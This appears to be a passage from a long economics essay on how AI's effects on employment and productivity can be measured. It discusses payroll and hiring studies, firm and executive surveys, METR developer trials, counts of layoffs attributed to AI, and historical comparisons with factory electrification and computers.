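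The study's headline number is also no longer calculated the same way. In August 2025, the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November version raised it to 16%. Both figures came from regressions that controlled for shocks to a whole firm, such as a bad year that reduced all its hiring. The 19% is a simple comparison without that adjustment. On the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points since then. Comparing the 19% with the original 13% would overstate the increase as six points.

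Meanwhile the adjusted estimates have become less certain. The team improved how it matches job titles to occupations and extended the data. Under the original rules for including firms, the estimated decline for the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 log points in the first version to 5.3 (about 5%), and it is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next most exposed group changed little.

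If two people had bet in August 2025 on when "the gap in the ADP study" would reach 15%, one could have said it already had and the other that it was only 13%.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

An occupation can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a firm's payroll included someone who wasn't on it the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from it. Both became rarer after 2022. Mass dismissals would have raised separations among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Separations there instead fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations, so the employment gap between the two groups came from hiring.

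Government records also show a decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each state and found an immediate drop in hires of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries after ChatGPT's release. Employment of that age group in those industries fell by 12% over ten quarters. Yet by early 2025 the hiring rate, meaning hires as a share of employment, had largely recovered, because employers were hiring for a smaller workforce. If a firm with 100 junior staff used to hire 20 a year, and now has 80 and hires 16, its rate is 20% both times. A milestone based on hiring rates would have shown the drop mostly reversed by early 2025, although the jobs had not come back.

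*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that both hiring and departures fell in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Terminations of permanent contracts fell by 23% and 6% respectively. Employers now make about 75,000 fewer such hires a year in the exposed occupations.

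Those changes can leave headcount almost unchanged. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, with 200 joining and 200 leaving each year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, then 144 join and 154 leave. Employment drops by 10 people, or 1%, even though employers hire 56 fewer people.

None of those 56 appears in a count of layoffs or in employers' announcements of AI layoffs, because nobody dismissed them. They may be unemployed, working in a café or still at university, and most will never know which job they would have had. A milestone based on dismissals could therefore give a false negative for years while firms shrink through resignations and retirements.

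### What would have happened without AI?

Researchers have to estimate how many young people would now work in the exposed occupations if generative AI did not exist, and they disagree about which comparison to use. Critics of the ADP study have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the aftereffects of the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, point to interest rates as an explanation for the decline in jobs exposed to AI. They analyzed 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released and just after the Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of rate increases in four decades. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical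 services, compared with fewer than 2% of workers in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for companies.

They also show that a general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for one year employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 people to 300, a fall of 25%. The group aged 26 to 30 loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it stays at 500.

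The timing argument is strong for the first six months but weaker for the next three years, when interest rates peaked and then fell while the gap kept widening. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly changed, although they admit that their sensitivity measure reflects older rate changes that mainly affected goods industries. They also found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where a hiring freeze should affect exposed and less exposed jobs more equally.

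Iscenko and Curto Millet's evidence of slow adoption is also weaker than it looks. The Census figure they cite, 12% adoption among large firms in late 2025, comes from the old, narrower question. Also, a manager who expects AI to do a trainee's work next year can stop hiring trainees without having installed any AI.

Their best evidence is that postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Postings are only a rough guide to hiring, though, because employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

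Overhiring by technology companies explains less, since the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations. The evidence on remote work conflicts. Using data from online professional profiles and job postings, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work removed much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on payroll data, the link with AI remained but the link with remote work did not.

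Another problem with using less exposed occupations as the stand-in is that AI may affect them too. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten people who would have joined the first group take jobs in the second instead. The counts become 90 and 110, which is a gap of 18% (1 − 90 ÷ 110) with no loss of total employment. This probably isn't the main explanation for the ADP result, because older workers' employment in the less exposed occupations grew at similar rates.

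### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Firms that have not adopted AI are another stand-in. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish records of everyone's monthly earnings and hours, and compared how these changed for adopters and non-adopters after ChatGPT appeared. If hours rose by 3% in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The effects they found were close to zero. By December 2024, average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% were implausible, even among people who used chatbots every day.

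Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young staff more than other workplaces did. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, because it uses recorded adoption rather than guesses about exposure.

The study's data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. The comparison between workplaces is blurred because about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where their employer did nothing to encourage it. The study also can't detect an effect that reaches both groups of workplaces. If an accounting firm with AI takes customers from one without it, the second firm may be the one that stops hiring, which would make AI appear to protect jobs.

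US data show a different pattern. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) followed 285,000 US firms through résumés and job postings, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms, mainly because of slower hiring, while senior employment kept rising. A firm that recruits an AI specialist is probably changing more than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot, which could explain the contrast with Denmark. Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI.

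Total employment at adopting firms often holds up or grows. In France, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites US evidence that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI products made for businesses. The earlier *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI, though employment fell when they used it for some purposes, such as administration.

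The elasticity model helps explain why such growth is weak evidence about the whole economy. A firm that lowers its price can win customers from its rivals, so it faces a much higher elasticity than its industry does. Every early adopter could grow while the industry's employment fell.

Youth hiring can weaken without AI, as it seems to have done in Canada. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline there. Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

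### What a headcount threshold would have to control for

The first explanation to consider is *the business cycle*, because young people suffer most whenever hiring slows. US unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5% in spring 2023 to 8.2% in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens examined several possible causes together, including weaker demand for labor and a shrinking foreign-born population. They attributed roughly a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. Even that third doesn't measure replacement, because employers who want AI skills still want to hire people.

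*Interest rates* need a separate control because they affect some industries more than others. Tucker estimated that they could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025. If they account for a quarter of the 12% decline, a decline of about 9% would be left for AI and everything else.

The choice of starting date matters most when accounting for *earlier overhiring*. The most exposed occupations have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed when measured from the mid-2020 peak, but about 17 when measured from 2018 and 2019. An average over several years before the pandemic is the safer baseline because it prevents anyone from choosing the top of a boom as the starting point.

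*Demographics* can change headcount even if everyone's chance of having a job stays the same. If the number of people aged 22 to 25 then falls by 4%, the number employed will also fall by 4%. Measuring the share of the age group that has a job removes this effect, but not the effect of changes in the group's makeup, such as a rise in the number of graduates or a fall in the number of immigrants.

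These controls can decide whether a milestone is met. Suppose a milestone required young people's employment in the most exposed occupations to fall by 15 points relative to the least exposed. In the ADP sample that goes back to 2018, the fall is 17.9 points without controls and 17.8 after controlling for interest rates, so the milestone would be met. But the fall is 9.1 points after controlling for education, and 8.0 after controlling for interest rates, education and remote work together, both well short of 15.

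Two forecasters could settle a bet by agreeing on one method in advance, and the Stanford team's monthly updates would let them check the result quickly. A government that wanted to know whether AI was replacing workers would still have to decide whether to control for education, and it couldn't determine that from the data.

A much larger effect would be easier to interpret. The recession of 2008 and 2009 cut total US employment by about 6%. If employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 30% at every age while the rest of the economy kept hiring, no reasonable choice of controls would make the decline disappear. But no decline so far has reached that threshold, and by the time one did, millions of people would already have lost their jobs or failed to find one.

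## What firms say AI has done to their jobs and output

Asking firms what AI has done to their headcount seems to avoid the argument over which workers or firms to compare. A finance director knows if the firm has lost a contract, bought new software or frozen hiring, and can say which of these changed headcount. If the director is right, researchers don't need to control for interest rates or education.

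But the director still has to guess what the firm would have done over the same months without AI. Suppose an insurer buys an AI tool for its claims department, loses 3% of its customers in the same year, and shrinks the department from 100 people to 95. If the department would have shrunk to 97 without the tool, AI eliminated two jobs. If managers would have kept all 100 people despite such a small loss of customers, AI eliminated five jobs, and if they would have cut five jobs anyway, it eliminated none.

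### The Census Bureau's question

The Census Bureau has twice used BTOS to ask businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the last six months. Tabarrok compared the answers from firms that used AI:

| Effect on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

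The share of AI users reporting any change fell from 5.4% to 4.3%, although AI improved a great deal in those two years. Over the same period, the share of all firms reporting that they used AI rose from about 5% in the first winter to 18% in the second, partly because the Bureau had broadened its question about use. As a result, the share of all firms that attributed a cut to AI almost tripled, from about 0.13% (5% × 2.6%) to 0.36% (18% × 2.0%), even though the share among AI users fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. Whether a milestone based on these cuts appeared closer or further away would therefore depend on whether it measured all firms or only AI users.

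Firms had expected larger effects. *The impact of AI on the workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported that in the first winter 6.5% expected AI to increase their employment within six months and 6.1% expected a decrease. The Bureau didn't ask again six months later, but after two years the shares reporting each change were about a third of those forecasts. Firms have been much better at predicting whether they will use AI than how it will affect their headcount.

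The question also records only the direction of a change. If two firms each cut 500 jobs because of AI and two others each hire one person, the survey shows two decreases and two increases, despite a net loss of 998 jobs.

AI replaces tasks more often than it changes headcount. In the first winter, 27% of firms using AI said it had taken over tasks that employees used to do, ten times the share that reported cutting headcount. In the second winter, the share reporting replaced tasks was only about 10%, perhaps because the broader question brought in many light users. But among firms where AI had replaced tasks, the share saying it had replaced a moderate or large number rose from 15% to 29%.

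In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more business functions, or had made more operational investments in it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for both factors, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks. For example, a retailer that has rebuilt its ordering and billing around AI may be more likely to cut jobs than one whose staff use a chatbot to write emails.

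The link between broader AI use and job cuts is only a correlation, and managers who have spent heavily on AI may be more inclined to credit it with later changes. Financial trouble is a less likely explanation, because firms with broader AI use tended to perform better commercially. If broader use does cause the cuts, their rarity is weak evidence of what AI could do. According to Tabarrok, 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI.

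Most firms may also answer "no change" when asked about any technology. The Census Bureau (2025) reported a similar result from a survey about 2022, which covered robotics as well as AI.

A differently worded question can produce a much larger number. In an August 2025 poll of more than 850 business leaders in seven countries, 40% said AI enables headcount cuts, according to insideHPC's *Study* (2025). A manager could truthfully say this without having cut any jobs.

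### What executives expect

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing business panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and don't pay them, whereas paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

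More than 90% of the executives said that AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee. They expected larger effects over the next three years. The researchers also put the same questions to about 3,000 US workers, whose average forecast for jobs had the opposite sign:

| Average answer | Jobs, past 3 years | Jobs, next 3 years | Sales per employee, past 3 years | Sales per employee, next 3 years |
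|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, four countries | 0.00% | −0.68% | +0.29% | +1.44% |
| US executives | −0.09% | −1.19% | +0.24% | +2.25% |
| US employees | +0.33% | +0.45% | +0.49% | +0.92% |

Forecasts by US executives and employees differ by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 2.5 million jobs if applied to the whole US workforce. Executives probably know more, since they decide whom to hire, but they were forecasting only for their own firms. Their answers leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and any jobs that customers' savings create elsewhere.

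Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by pointing to the panels' record. Executives who expect their firm to grow faster than others are usually right, although the actual difference is only about half as large as they predicted. But that record concerns total sales and employment, which anyone can check a year later. Nobody can check in the same way how much of a change was due to AI, so executives who forecast headcount well could still misjudge AI's effect on it.

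The survey's answer options limit the size of the effect it can show. Executives chose among five options, from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%, and the researchers counted the two extreme answers as changes of 7.5%. A firm that had replaced half its staff with AI would count as a 7.5% cut, and even if every firm in the four countries had done so, the average would be −7.5%. The design was sensible for 2025, when effects were tiny, but the survey would need new options to measure much larger changes.

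In the British panel, the job losses that executives expected over three years grew from 0.8% to 1.4% between early 2025 and the following winter. Asked a follow-up question, some of those who expected losses said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures.

### Two answers from the same finance director

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found a way to test such answers for consistency. Around the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 US finance executives and asked separately how much AI had changed their firm's revenue, its employment and its output per worker. The answers on revenue and employment imply a figure for productivity:

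Implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 1%, for example, revenue per worker rose by about 2%. For 2025, the executives' answers implied an average gain in revenue per worker of 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues show in an appendix that the executives reported a gain of 1.8% when asked directly about output per worker.

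The researchers think the likely reason is delay, because staff may work more efficiently for some time before the firm sells more. In support, they note that the executives' answers for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%, the same as their direct answer for 2025. But the 2026 figure was a forecast, and overly optimistic executives could have produced the same pattern. The firms' 2026 accounts will help only a little, since they will show total revenue and not the part due to AI.

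### Feeling faster

Researchers have checked such impressions against measured times in software development. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). Yet the developers believed afterward that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

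The developers' misjudgment is more relevant here than the slowdown. They had done the work themselves and still could not tell whether AI had helped, while an executive has to judge a whole firm's work over three years. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it involved early 2025 tools and developers who knew their projects extremely well. It was also unusual. In a review cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15% to 30%.

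METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 others. This time the original group took 18% less time on tasks with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

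Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI then reduces the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

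As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will work without it, so the comparison will get harder to make. Firms face a similar problem. The insurer's finance director can still remember how the claims department worked before AI, but after five years of new staff and procedures, perhaps nobody will.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, with better questions than most surveys, asking how AI had changed their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. The two can differ. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but doesn't matter much to the project. The median answer was three times as fast for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times as much for value, depending on the question's wording.

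METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see public work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Self-reports of AI's effect on productivity vary widely with the question asked. The groups and periods in this table differ, but the reported effects generally get smaller as the questions move from a person's own work toward the firm's sales.

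| What people estimated | Who answered | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of their own work | Technical workers | 3 times as fast (median) | METR |
| Value of their own work | Technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times as much (medians) | METR |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | US workers | 2.16% | Bick and colleagues |
| Output per worker in 2025 | US finance executives | +1.8% | Baslandze and colleagues |
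| Revenue and employment in 2025, combined | US finance executives | +0.6% per worker | Baslandze and colleagues |
| Sales per employee over three years | US executives | +0.24% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Exaggeration can explain some of this pattern, but real time savings can also fail to increase a firm's sales. An accountant who finishes a tax return an hour early may spend the hour checking it, and the client still pays the same fee. Someone could make AI's effect on work look large or small by choosing a question from the top or bottom of the table.

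### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Public announcements seem more reliable than survey answers because companies make them under their own names. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce, sorted by the reason they give. It began listing AI as a reason in 2023. In 2025, employers cited AI as the reason for about 55,000 of some 1.2 million announced cuts, or just under 5%.

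Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers typically lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people a month, so AI's share of all layoffs would be about 0.3%. Challenger's percentage is much higher mainly because most layoffs are never publicly announced. Anyone setting a milestone of "10% of layoffs due to AI" would have to specify whether it covers all layoffs or only announced ones.

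Both counts also miss jobs that firms leave unfilled. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance executives, who expected AI to reduce US employment by about 500,000 in 2026 alone, more than twice Goldman's total for three and a half years. The executives may have been too pessimistic.

Companies may blame AI for unrelated job cuts to impress investors, and companies that sell AI can also present their own cuts as proof that their product works. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because it could anger their remaining staff, a union or politicians.

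A company may also give different explanations of the same cut, so a count of AI layoffs could include all of it or none, depending on which explanation is used. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a memo that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was the company's culture and that AI wasn't really driving the cuts, at least not yet.

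Firms can sincerely attribute job cuts to AI and still be wrong. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union took the case to the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. A running total of announced AI cuts would still include those 45 jobs unless someone removed them.

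### Would disclosure rules help?

US employers that plan a mass layoff generally have to notify the authorities in advance. In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox to its form, asking whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoff. Journalists reported over the following months that no employer had ticked it. Perhaps none of those layoffs involved automation, but an employer has little to gain from ticking the box and may fear the publicity.

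In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a broader rule, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on how AI has affected their jobs. The reports would cover layoffs, new hires, retraining and positions that employers chose not to fill because of AI. Including unfilled positions would be an improvement because British executives expect most of the reduction in jobs to come from hiring less.

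Mandatory reports would cover more firms than voluntary announcements do, use common definitions and arrive on a fixed schedule. But they would still depend on each employer's guess about what would have happened without AI, which is harder to make for unfilled positions than for layoffs. A manager who never advertised a job may not know whether AI, a weak market or a tight budget was the reason. If lawyers reviewed the forms, they would probably advise reporting AI as the cause only when there was no other plausible explanation.

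A rule requiring employers to report facts instead of causes would avoid much of this. They could report how many people they employ, hire and lose in each occupation, which business functions use AI, and when each began using it. Researchers could then compare firms that had deployed AI widely with those that hadn't, instead of relying on employers' explanations. They would still disagree about which firms to compare, as they do with payroll data, but they would know which firms had used AI and for what.

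## How long electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Even perfect reports from employers would record only effects that had already happened, so a milestone's usefulness depends on how long those effects take to appear. Nobody yet knows how long that will be for AI. The whole record is available for electricity and computers, and it shows when a change would have appeared in each of the adoption, employment and productivity figures. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

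### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most American factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how it turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

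Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. In 1895, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, and found the motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts. This made sense because the mill already had the shafts and could now draw its power from a dam some distance away.

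In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in this way. One department could work at night without turning the shafts in the others, and the factory no longer needed belt holes in its floors, through which fires could spread. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost (25% × 3%).

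The larger gains came from *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel where belts had been, more light reached the floor, and operators could control a machine's speed more precisely. In 1901 Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports on electric drive, in which output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

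Engineers knew about the main benefit by 1901, but unit drive became the most common method only around the 1920s. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Unit drive also needed motors with five to seven times the total capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

David attributed much of the delay to existing factories, as Pethokoukis (2023) recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Owners could not profitably replace plants that still worked, and it took time for enough architects and engineers to learn to design the new kind. Cheap electricity also came late. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional power companies' prices fell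 substantially in real terms.

### What an observer would have concluded

The table uses Devine's figures for US manufacturing, with growth rates calculated from his index of output per hour.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour, previous ten years | Change in total hours worked, previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% a year | +30% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year | +39% |
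| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year | +25% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year | −5% |

The fastest productivity growth on record began soon after 1920, but earlier data gave little sign of it. In 1900, an observer could reasonably have dismissed electricity as a source of factory power. By 1910, electricity's share of factory power had grown fivefold while productivity growth had slipped, so it might have looked popular but unimportant. An observer in 1920 would have had even better grounds for that conclusion, since motors now supplied most factory power and productivity had just grown more slowly than in either of the previous two decades.

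If growth was steady within each decade, a milestone of 3% annual growth in output per hour, averaged over five years, would have been passed in 1922. With a ten-year average, which is less sensitive to booms, it would have been passed in 1924. Both dates are about 40 years after the first factory motors and more than 20 after Crocker's report. Even these dates are optimistic, because the productivity index comes from estimates that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961. People in the 1920s could only have worked out a rougher measure from the manufacturing census.

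Electricity would have reached an adoption milestone of half of all factory power shortly before 1919, a few years before the productivity threshold. The milestone would have given some warning, though partly by luck. Most of the benefit came from motors built into individual machines, known as unit drive, but the power share did not distinguish them from motors that turned old line shafts. A direct measure of unit drive would have been more informative, but Devine notes that nobody ever collected comprehensive data on which system factories used. Surveys that count any use of AI as adoption have the same weakness as the power share.

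Headcount would have misled people for longer. Total hours worked in manufacturing rose by 74% between 1899 and 1919, while electricity's share rose from 5% to 53%. In the next decade, output rose by 64% with 5% fewer hours. A milestone that required a 10% fall in hours would not have been met by 1929. By 1937, hours were 16% below their 1919 level, but the Great Depression had intervened, so nobody could have taken the fall as a sign of electrification.

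### Was it really electricity?

In the standard account, electricity did little for productivity until factories reorganized around it, and then raised productivity everywhere. The shares in the table partly support this. Electric power's share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s. If every motor had brought the same benefit at once, productivity should have risen slightly more in the 1910s. Instead, output per hour rose by 12% in the 1910s and 72% in the 1920s. Either the later motors raised productivity far more than the earlier ones, as unit drive would imply, or something besides electricity contributed.

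Total factor productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a cause that reached almost all of manufacturing. David and Wright think there were two such causes, electricity and the end of mass immigration from Europe, which war interrupted and Congress then closed off. Relative to other prices, industrial wages rose to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

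*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses an estimate, based on a statistical comparison of industries, that electric unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in the 1920s. That growth had risen from 0.5% to 5.3% a year, so unit drive would account for half of the 4.8-point increase. This rough estimate assumes that industries that adopted more unit drive had no other advantage over the rest.

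Better management may also have raised productivity. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites the Ford Motor Company, which in the early 1920s cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 days. Electric power helped make such a production line practical, but so did Ford's control of its mines, ships and railways.

Other countries did not have a surge like the American one, which suggests that electricity alone was not enough. In British manufacturing, annual growth in total factor productivity rose from 0.6% before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, still far below the American rate. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* and found no general productivity boost from electric power.

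Other historians question whether there was a delay. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, studied US industries county by county from 1890 to 1940. It compared places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants, and industries that had used more or less energy before electrification. It found that labor productivity gains from electricity were "rapid and long-lasting". Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* followed individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't.

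Productivity can rise quickly in some factories while growing slowly across the whole sector. If electrifying makes a factory 20% more productive at once, and another 20% of factories electrify over ten years, sector productivity rises by about 4% in total, or 0.4% a year. A comparison between factories would easily show the 20% gain, but 0.4% a year could pass for ordinary variation in a national series. This changes the usual lesson for AI, because researchers in 1910 might not have needed to wait for the 1920s to see the gains if they had tracked which factories electrified and what happened to them.

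Fiszbein and colleagues found that as firms adopted electricity, productivity rose without job growth where firms were initially large, while output and employment both grew where firms were small. Whether a headcount milestone was met would therefore have depended on the size of the firms it covered.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Intel had sold its first microprocessor in 1971 and IBM had introduced its first personal computer in 1981, yet US output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1973. From 1995 to 2004 it grew by about 3% a year. Growth then fell back to roughly 1.5% a year for about 15 years.

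One explanation for the slow start is that there were still few computers. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines supplied no more than 1.5% of the services businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, and that computers still supplied under 14% in 1990. They compare the computerization of the late 1980s to the electrification of factories at the start of the century. Crafts goes further and denies that there was much of a paradox. By his figures, information technology was already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to US growth before 1995, more than electricity had added before 1919. He argues that the puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon.

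Measurement problems may also have hidden some of the gains. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that most computers went to service industries, where output is hard to measure. A bank customer who can check a balance at midnight gets better service, but the bank's recorded output may not change.

David's own explanation was that computers raised productivity only after firms had changed their procedures. The effort of changing them could itself depress measured productivity, since statistics largely leave out that kind of investment. Studies of individual firms support his explanation, because gains arrived some time after the firms had reorganized work around computers. David and Wright add that the personal computer's flexibility was also a drawback, since a machine designed for everyone needed a lot of adaptation before it suited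 any particular job.

The acceleration in productivity growth after 1995 had several sources. Computer makers became much more productive, other firms invested heavily in computers, and productivity also improved in the rest of the economy. Robert Gordon attributed almost two-fifths of the acceleration to the cyclical boom of those years, but Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh thought that share was too high.

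The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation. A distinction in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) may help explain it. An invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it, though output per hour stays permanently higher. A technology like the dynamo keeps growth up for longer because it leads to further inventions. Computing might have behaved like a dynamo until about 2004 and more like a light bulb afterward, although further inventions did keep appearing, with smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning all maturing during the slow years.

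An observer in 1990 would have seen computers in offices everywhere and a decade of ordinary productivity growth, and might have wrongly concluded that computers didn't matter. Growth picked up about five years later. Suppose a milestone had required output per hour to grow by an average of 2.5% a year over five years. With the rounded rates above, the economy would have reached it in 1999, 28 years after the microprocessor, but by 2006 the average would have fallen below 2.5% again. Judged by this milestone, computers would have transformed the economy by 1999 but not by 2006, although firms relied on them more in 2006. A milestone of this kind therefore needs a rule for whether it can be reversed.

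### Is AI spreading faster?

Adoption rates are comparable only if they cover the same kind of user and are measured from the same starting point. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product, taking 1981 for the personal computer, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. About three years later, 20% of working-age US adults used a personal computer, 30% used the internet and 55% used generative AI. In workplaces, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer had, according to their 2024 survey.

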